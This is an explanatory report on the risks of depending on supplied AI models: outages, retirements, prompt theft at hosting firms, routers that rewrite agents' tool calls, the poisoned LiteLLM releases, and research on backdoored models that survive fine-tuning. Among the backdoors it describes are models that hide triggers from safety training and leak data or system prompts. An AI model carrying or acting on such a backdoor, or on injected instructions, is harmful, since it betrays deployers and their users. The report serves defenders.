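nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* points out that the count of user-reported disruptions does not measure uptime. It reflects complaints from people, who mostly notice trouble in chat apps. Failed API calls from a deployer's server do not themselves generate reports, and the API can work while the app's login page is broken. The count also does not show how long a disruption lasted.

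An outage report does not show which company was at fault. *Ookla*, a blog post on the data from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, explains that a task can stall because of a fault in the app, the provider's login or routing, the cloud service they run on, or the network that connects users to them. One fault at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 US reports.

The 99.05% figure for the Claude API is closer to what a deployer needs, and it suggests that growth was not the only reason for Claude's poor showing. However, it comes from the provider's own status data and averages over customers who may have had very different experiences. Notebookcheck found OpenAI reporting 99.64% for ChatGPT in September 2026, but that figure covers a chat product in a different period. A deployer learns most from its own log of failed requests, because the log covers the model it uses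 during the hours it uses it.

### Retirement and refusal of supply

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 14 April 2026 it announced that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would stop working on 15 June, 62 days later. That date fell three days into the Fable 5 suspension, so a customer that had moved early from Opus 4 to Fable 5 would have lost the new model and then the old one.

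Companies that build on a model have to pass the provider's notice on to their own customers. Make's customers assemble automated workflows from ready-made modules. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that any workflow still using the two models would fail. A business that had set up one of these workflows and forgotten about it had to read the warning and act on it to keep the workflow running.

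Intermediaries can also withdraw a model before its developer does. The data company Snowflake dropped Opus 4 on 1 May, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, 45 days before Anthropic did. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for models on their services, so a deployer has to check the dates of the company that serves its requests.

Deployers face a model retirement about once a year. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each had a retirement date 12 to 14 months after the date in its version name. Deployers can use each move to a new model to rehearse for an unplanned switch.

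A provider can cut off one customer while still supplying others. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, the new owner of the coding company Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes a shutoff on 12 November, 76 days later, which it describes as the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI would also withhold new models until then. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

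OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk's takeover, and said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX also competes with OpenAI in building models, so commercial motives may have played a part.

Cursor had more alternatives than most deployers would. It had its own Composer models, and *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. In *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, Popular AI (2026) expected that developers, who had done nothing to provoke the decision, could still connect OpenAI's models with their own API keys but would lose some features that depend on access through Cursor.

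### What a fallback needs

A fallback is a second way to get the work done. Which ones are of any use depends on why the model disappeared:

| Event | Notice | Another model from the same provider | The same model from another host | Another provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mainly on Fable 5, July 2026 | None | Mostly available | Possibly | Available |
| Fable 5 suspension | None | Available | Unavailable | Available |
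| Retirement of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 62 days | Available | Depends on the host's dates | Available |
| OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor | 76 days | Unavailable | Unclear | Available |

If the main model works for a fraction a of the time, and the fallback works in a fraction f of the cases when the main model is down, the product works for a fraction

a + (1 − a) f

of the time. With a at 99.05%, a fallback that works nine times in ten cuts 20 hours of disruption per quarter to about 2. One that works half the time leaves 10. The value of f refers only to the hours when the main model is down, so a shared fault can make it much lower than the second provider's usual availability. On 3 September 2026 several major chatbots failed on the same day, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

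Testing prompts on the second model is the least expensive way to raise f. The deployer writes a version of each prompt for that model, runs the same test cases on both models, and repeats the tests whenever either model changes. Continuously sending a small share of real traffic to the second model also reveals expired keys and rejected settings before an emergency. Greenberg Traurig advises checking aliases (names that may point to different model versions over time) and any automatic routing that could lead back to a suspended model. It adds that data-handling rules or promises to customers may require a review before the deployer sends its data to a substitute.

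Capacity is harder to secure, because everyone needs it at once. By Menlo's estimate Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs. If its whole service failed, all that demand moved to competitors in proportion to their size, and spending tracked computing load, each competitor would face

1 / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.2

times its normal traffic. A competitor would probably limit how many requests each customer could send, and an account that had never used more than a trickle might get very little. Reserved capacity solves this, but the deployer pays for it even when it sits idle. A cheaper plan is to decide in advance which requests can wait, so that overnight reports queue while customers still get answers.

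A product's accumulated data must also work with another model. The deployer should keep conversation histories, instructions, tool definitions and fine-tuning examples in its own storage, in a format that any model can use. Agents need regular plain-text summaries of their progress, because another model may be unable to read the original model's reasoning blocks. A new model can then resume from the last summary, and perhaps half an hour of work is lost instead of the whole task.

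Even a well-prepared substitute model will often perform worse, and the business has to decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. Suppose a support system handles 1,000 questions a day, and its usual model resolves 80% of them while the fallback resolves 65%. During an outage, staff would have 350 unresolved questions a day instead of 200. A company with enough people on call can switch at once, while a company without them might let the fallback answer simple questions about opening hours and deliveries, and hold refunds until the main model returns.

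## Break-ins at the systems that serve models

Deployers often add a router or gateway so they can switch models when one goes down. Each router or gateway also gives another company or piece of software access to their requests.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent running on their laptop to fix a failing test. The agent packs the instruction, some source files and a list of available tools into a request. A client library then translates the request into the format a particular provider expects. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library of this kind.

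A client library runs inside the agent's program, so malicious code in the library can read every prompt and change every reply. It can also read anything else the program can access on the laptop, such as passwords and cloud keys, even if they never appear in a prompt.

Many companies pass requests through a gateway that they run themselves. The gateway carries the traffic of every team that uses it and stores the company's keys for all its providers, so an intruder gets both that traffic and keys that can run models at the company's expense. LiteLLM can be run as such a gateway, and SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes attacks on a flaw that let outsiders insert their own commands into its database queries. Gateways can also leak secrets without an attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that its gateway, when combined with certain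 custom filters, had copied customers' API keys in plain text into spending logs.

An outside router such as OpenRouter may then choose the hosting firm. Encryption protects the connection on either side of the router, but the router has to decrypt the request to pass it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router can read the whole exchange, including the input and output of every tool. The agent can't tell whether the router returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. Some routers forward requests to a reseller, which may forward them again, and each of these companies has the same access.

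The hosting firm also decrypts the request so that the model can process the text. An intruder at the point where requests arrive can copy them. One who gets further in might add hidden instructions to every prompt or replace the model's weights file. The reply travels back through the same systems.

In the example, the model might return a tool call that runs the tests. An intruder on the return path could add a second command that copies the laptop's login keys to another server, and the agent would run both with the developer's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to influence what the model writes. When a router changes the reply, the model may have worked correctly, so testing it would not uncover the problem.

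A stolen prompt exposes only what it contained. The theft can still be serious if the prompt included source code or a password, although the company can cancel the password. An altered tool call can fetch files that never appeared in any prompt, delete data or install a program that stays on the machine. The agent also sends the result of each call back along the same path, so the intruder can read the result and remove the extra command from the conversation before the model sees it. A log on the developer's laptop would still show the command, but someone would have to check it.

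### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore and his research team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested whether anyone was reading prompts without permission. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how they planted canary tokens, which are fake secrets that reveal when somebody uses them, in two million prompts. The team sent the prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of credentials. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the fake secrets included passwords, server names and keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud.

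The AWS keys belonged to an empty account that nobody had any reason to access. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if someone tried to use it, the researchers could tell which prompt had been read.

Intruders broke into at least three hosting firms, beginning in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account of the thefts. In the largest case, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request. The thief took every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it first reached the provider.

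The thief tried some keys within hours. After logging in, the thief looked for stored files and passwords, tried to add new users to keep access, and tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. This activity involved tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On 1 November the thief used an AI-driven hacking tool called ARTEX to check which keys still worked. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the three firms at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both.

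The planted account held nothing of value, but the hosting firms processed the bait alongside real customers' requests. Dragos is almost certain that the thieves also copied the customers' requests.

### What zero data retention covers

Some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, defines this as not routinely storing prompts and responses after the provider has processed the request. The setting limits how much old data an intruder can find, but the text still has to be in the provider's systems while the model processes it, and an intruder with access at that point can copy it.

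The promise also binds only the company that makes it. Dragos found sellers on a marketplace for model access who offered the lowest prices and used request logging to collect whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand.

That seller also tried an AWS key that Dragos had sent through a different router. The router's operator had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. They also found a seller who added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

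Dragos also sent prompts to the models of an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory. From July to October, the laboratory opened the planted links in over half of these prompts, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. It also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to American hosting firms that resell the laboratory's models, so information from those prompts was reaching the laboratory.

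MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to OpenRouter's report on 24 November and described much the same behaviour. According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero retention. The monitoring had logged the links and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched it off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the logged links. Apart from the opening of links, it found no disclosure of prompts or replies to outsiders in the requests it checked.

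Security systems may open links for good reasons, such as checking for malware. But a link to a private document often lets anyone who has it read the document. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of them to treat any secrets in their requests to those models as leaked.

Automatic scanning does not as easily explain what happened to another planted link. Someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log of extracted links would also have contained it. Either way, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than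 three weeks.

OpenRouter customers can restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). A separate setting excludes providers that may store data, but the default allows them. If a customer only opts out of training, OpenRouter excludes providers that train on prompts but may still use one that stores them. All these settings filter providers by their policies, and the Dragos results show that what happens to the data can differ from a provider's policy.

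### OpenRouter's response and the limits of attribution

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified every customer who might be affected. Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautions rather than responses to proven violations. These endpoints have to pass validation to regain the status. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

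By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three companies it dropped. They may not be the three in which Dragos found intruders, because OpenRouter acted on its own investigations and the Dragos study also gave it reasons to drop companies that had ignored their own data policies. On its page, OpenRouter links to notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together, and says that not every affected provider has published one. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked from requests in June and July.

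The planted secrets are very good evidence that a particular prompt leaked, but weaker evidence of where it leaked. If the researchers sent the prompt directly to one provider, they can suspect that provider or a company behind it. If they used a router, every company on the route had the secret, so they need to compare several routes to narrow down the source. They also learn little about the thief's identity from a rented server.

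A secret that nobody uses proves even less. A thief who wants source code has no need to try the AWS keys, and a careful one may suspect a trap. Suppose a thief copies a share c of a provider's traffic and tries a share t of the keys in it. With n planted keys, the chance of catching the thief at least once is

1 − (1 − ct)ⁿ.

If the thief copies 1% of the traffic and tries one key in ten, 200 planted keys give only an 18% chance of detection, while 2,000 give about 86%. A provider that passes a small test could easily have an intruder like this. The method also detects only reading, so an intruder who altered tool calls and left the planted keys alone would not set off an alarm.

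### Routers that rewrite tool calls

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers and found nine that injected malicious code into replies. Seventeen used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after seeing its private key.

The researchers bought access to 28 of the routers through Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and through shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities. One of the paid routers (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2.0%) injected code.

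These rates come from cheap and free services, many of which a cautious business would never consider. They don't apply to Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's own API or a large commercial router. The paid sample is also tiny. Even if the 28 paid routers had been drawn at random from all such routers, finding one bad router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

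The real number in the sample may be higher than nine, since two routers used triggers designed to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, in which a router behaves normally until certain conditions are met, such as a minimum number of requests. Another method tampers with dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs. If the model suggests installing a well-known package, the router might replace its name with that of a malicious one, and the altered command would look ordinary to a developer who glanced at it.

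An honest router operator can cause the same trouble by relying on a dishonest or careless supplier. To test this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up decoys with weak security. Strangers ran 100 million tokens on the leaked key. The decoys attracted about two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval, so an altered tool call would have run.

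Liu and colleagues point out that no provider protects responses cryptographically all the way from the model to the client. If providers signed their responses, an agent could detect changes made on the way.

### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

Attackers can also reach deployers through the software that connects to models, without breaking into a router or hosting firm. They did this twice in 2026 through LiteLLM, which users download from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

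The first compromise began with Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's release process ran to scan software for known vulnerabilities. According to Datadog Security Labs, a hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and its campaign then moved through the package registry npm, Aqua Security's internal code, and the security company Checkmarx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the use of Trivy exposed an API token, which led to the malicious releases.

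On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, and 1.82.8 soon after. They left the source code unchanged, as the attackers who compromised SolarWinds' Orion had done.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, encrypted them and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file that Python processes every time it starts. A machine could therefore have its credentials stolen even if LiteLLM was installed only because another package needed it. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the release to PyPI.

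LiteLLM brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate, replaced its maintainers' credentials and built a new release pipeline with stronger checks. It also began signing its Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run.

The October compromise went through that new pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a configuration file that somebody at LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

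An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The agent system needed access to GitHub to propose code changes, and someone had given it a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, though a narrower credential would have been enough. That token let the attacker change any of the project's repositories. Two-factor login did not prevent this because the token came from a session that had already passed it. The attacker then ran automated jobs that leaked more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. They also searched LiteLLM's other systems, mainly for keys to AI providers.

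The attacker got past two more safeguards at LiteLLM. They first tried to redirect the release system to a malicious repository through the usual approval process. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Releases also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, and now let any two engineers release a version. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

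The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The signature was genuine, as it had been on the backdoored Orion update.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, about three hours according to Snyk | 103 minutes |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Poisoned, removed after 160 minutes |
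| Also safe, according to LiteLLM | Users of its cloud service and of earlier versions | Users of its private enterprise release and of earlier versions |

The official Docker image was not affected in March because it used fixed versions of its components and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI. A customer who switched to the image for that reason could have installed the malware with it in October.

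### Counting downloads and victims

Accounts of the March release disagree about how long it was available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, and that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers everyone who, between 10:39 and 16:00, installed or upgraded the package without pinning a version, and that is the sensible period for a deployer to check.

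The most commonly reported number, 3.4 million downloads a day, is LiteLLM's normal traffic, not a count of victims. At that rate, people would download some version of LiteLLM about 94,000 times in 40 minutes and 425,000 times in three hours. Many of these people would get an older version because their software is set to install a specific one.

The October figures suggest how many downloads were poisoned in March. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads of the poisoned version, 1.107.0 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). At March's normal rate, there would have been about 243,000 downloads of all versions in the same 103 minutes, so roughly one in five was poisoned. If that share also held in March, there were between 19,000 and 86,000 poisoned downloads then. This estimate is crude because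 the normal rate may have changed by October.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many victims there were. An automated build system may fetch the same package dozens of times a day, while a company that downloads it once may copy it to hundreds of servers. TeamPCP claimed to have stolen data from hundreds of thousands of devices in March, according to Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*, but criminals have reason to exaggerate such figures.

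Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, was among the March victims. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the later release, Martin writes. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, however, the attacker was trying AWS credentials stolen through it to see which AI models each account could run. Criminals who take over cloud accounts can run models and leave the owners with the bill. The thief in the Dragos study may have wanted to use Bedrock in the same way.

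The service providers in Cloud Hopper had administrator rights on their customers' computers, which hosting firms don't normally have. The LiteLLM malware came closer to giving attackers that kind of access, because it took credentials from the customers' own machines.

### Whether intruders have altered a model

In the cases above, investigators reported stolen data, rewritten replies and poisoned software, but none reported that an intruder had changed a model that a leading developer was serving. The attack that came closest to a developer hit Mistral, a French company. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including Mistral's client library. The malware ran when a customer's program loaded the library, so programs that contacted Mistral's API without the library, as LiteLLM does, did not run the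 malware.

These cases don't rule out that someone has altered a served model without anyone noticing. Three hosting firms missed intruders, in at least one case for months, and learned of them only because the thieves tried to use what they had stolen. An intruder could change a model's behaviour without stealing anything or changing the weights. Hidden text added to every prompt, like the marketplace seller's 1,000 tokens, can change the answers, and checking the weights file would not reveal it.

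## Whether a backdoor in a supplied model survives fine-tuning

A backdoor in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, whereas an intruder at a hosting firm can affect only the requests that pass through that firm. Although fine-tuning changes the weights, businesses can't rely on it to remove a backdoor. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, ordinary fine-tuning often weakened backdoors but rarely removed them.

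### How researchers measure a backdoor

The triggers that set off a backdoor in the experiments below include a comment in a code file, a company's name in a file path, the user's language and the length of the conversation. To test a model, researchers prepare matching inputs with and without the trigger and count how often the model does what the attacker wants:

attack success rate = P(target behaviour | trigger present)

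false trigger rate = P(target behaviour | trigger absent)

An attacker wants a backdoor with a high success rate and a false trigger rate close to zero, because a model that uploaded passwords at random would soon be noticed. The model also has to do its normal work well, or nobody will deploy it.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often a backdoor activates with and without its trigger. Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents on 100 inputs with the trigger and 100 without. They saw no false triggers during the final stage of training, but even if the true rate were 3%, a test of that size would show none about one time in 20. Percentages from different papers are also not directly comparable, because some researchers give the model one attempt at each input, while others count an input as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

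### How a backdoor could get in

An employee of the developer, or an intruder on its network, could add harmful examples to the training data or replace the weights shortly before release. People without such access can tamper with a copy instead. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) suggested that an attacker might pretend to mirror a well-known model, or offer a model supposedly specialised for some field. Checking the developer's signature would expose the false mirror's copy, but not a model altered before the developer signed it.

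An outsider can poison the training data without any access to the developer, because developers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could supply.

The number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.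 In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that behavior. They also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters and so might need to publish many more than 250.

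A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through later training. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them further on only clean data to act as agents that operate a command line. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a script. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one backdoor could serve many purposes.

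One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's own machines. With this trigger, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

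These rates look high because they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If every prompt had the same success rate p per attempt, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927 gives p ≈ 8%. The true average per attempt must be at least that high, because when prompts differ in difficulty, the same average produces fewer prompts with at least one success.

A trigger like the file path lets an attacker target one company through a model that thousands use, much as SUNBURST's operators pursued only a few of the networks they could reach. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything on the target's computers, and other deployers would see nothing unusual.

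Businesses that fine-tune a model can also introduce a backdoor through their own training data. Some train a cheap agent on recordings of a stronger one at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the stronger agent would encounter. Recordings in which it obeyed them then made up 5% of the training data in a customer-service test and 2.3% in a web-browsing test. When the trained agents saw the same instructions, they leaked user data in 100% of the customer-service tasks and about 92% of the web-browsing tasks, up from 17% and 41% before training.

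### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

If the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning does not directly penalise the hidden behaviour. The behaviour may still fade, because updates made for other reasons also change the weights it relies on.

Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a backdoor in BERT, a language model then commonly adapted to classify text, could survive fine-tuning. They poisoned the model's weights, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adding a rare string such as "cf" made the fine-tuned model label nearly every negative review as positive, while its accuracy on normal reviews stayed close to that of a clean model.

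In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in newer language models could survive safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this included training on human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

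Zhan and colleagues ran experiments closer to what a company like Cursor does with a supplied model. They planted their credential-stealing backdoor in three open-weight coding models, then trained the models further as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of successful programming sessions, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks. The fine-tuning data shared no tasks with the data used to plant the backdoor.

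They also made a second, strengthened version of each backdoored model before the developer's training began. The table shows how often each version uploaded the credentials when the trigger was present.

| Model size | Backdoor | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
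| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | – | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the backdoor's weakening happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed little after that. The last two columns differ by one or two points, which is only one or two test inputs out of 100, so they show no real effect in either direction. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session, the rate for the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with so few inputs that could also be chance.

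The 30-billion-parameter model is a poor stand-in for a product that somebody would buy. It solved 101 of 300 programming tasks in a standard test before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, and the developer's training did not repair it. Anyone who compared it with the published scores would have noticed that something was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, because it solved none of the tasks at first and 9% after all the training.

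### Why some backdoors last longer

Zhan and colleagues identified two properties that help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. The first is its strength, meaning how probable the attacker's output is when the trigger is present. The second, which they call gradient compatibility, is whether the developer's updates push the weights in a direction that reinforces the backdoor.

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, a number that falls as the attacker's output becomes more probable. Training works by computing a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and moving the weights a small step the other way. If g_c is the gradient for the developer's clean data, g_b the gradient for the backdoor, and η the size of the step, then one step changes the backdoor loss to approximately

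L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c).

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the developer's clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, each step weakens it. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on it.

To check this, the researchers built variants of the 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them the same way. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the backdoor generally survived better in the more compatible ones, though not always. The formula describes a single small step, and both gradients change over 3,000 steps, so it explains a tendency but can't predict the final rate.

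The researchers made their backdoor more durable without the developer's data. They used separate programming sessions, which raised survival at all three sizes. An attacker who knows only that customers will train the model for coding could therefore prepare for this in advance. A fine-tuner with an unusual task might be a little safer, but nobody has shown how much.

### Why a low success rate can be enough

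A backdoor that succeeds only 8% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker can often try again. A failed attempt usually leaves no sign. The agent reads the file containing the trigger and carries on with its normal work, so nobody has a reason to investigate. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises quickly with n.

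| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in ten attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 8% | 57% | 36 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 76% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

An agent working through a large code base could encounter a trigger ten times in a morning if the attacker managed to put it in enough files. One success may be enough, since stolen credentials keep working until somebody revokes them.

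However, the attempts may not be independent. In these tests, the researchers made the model choose its most probable output at every step, so repeating the same input would have produced the same result. A 20% rate therefore means the backdoor worked in about 20 of 100 different situations. If an agent keeps reading the same file in similar circumstances, the trigger might work every time or never. The formula is more accurate for ten attempts in ten different projects.

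Spreading the trigger across many deployers also helps the attacker. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents on the same backdoored model, and each agent reads a popular software package containing the trigger once. If each agent has an 8% chance of leaking credentials, 80 companies would lose them on average. But if the agents use similar software and read the package in similar ways, the attack could fail almost everywhere or succeed at hundreds of companies.

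### Other agents and another kind of trigger

The backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning much better than the ordinary ones in the coding experiment. They trained customer-service agents on data in which half the examples contained the backdoor, and web-browsing agents on data in which a quarter did, then fine-tuned both on clean data. The customer-service agents still leaked user information in more than 90% of tasks, and the web agents in 100%.

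The web result is surprising because the clean data came from the same collection that had contained the poison, with the harmful examples removed. If retraining on familiar data were enough to overwrite a backdoor, it should have worked there.

The gap between these results and Zhan's has several possible causes. The coding experiment repeated its 5,000 recordings almost five times, for a total of 24,000 training examples. The clean sets for customer service had 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks in the test. The rest were general examples of tool use. The scoring also differed. Boisvert and colleagues counted the backdoor as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues looked only at the agent's next response. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

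Both teams agree that a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning. In the customer-service test, Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its normal success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during training, so the agent never lost a reward for responding to it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then finished the task would have received the full reward.

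Most backdoor experiments assume that an attacker puts the trigger in the text the model reads. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead. Language models encode each token's position, so they can learn to behave differently once a conversation passes a certain length.

In one experiment, a model learned to reveal its system prompt, the private instructions that a deployer writes for it, whenever the input was long enough. The researchers then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

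A backdoor triggered by conversation length can activate without further action by the attacker. In a simulated chat, Wen and colleagues taught a model to email the conversation to an outsider. It produced a correct email command in 1% of chats below 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more. A backdoor like this would put every deployer with long conversations at risk at about the same time. It would probably also be discovered sooner than one meant for a few victims, because so many people would trigger it.

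### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A fine-tuner that knows the trigger can train the model on examples that contain the trigger and show normal behaviour. Usually, though, the fine-tuner does not know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

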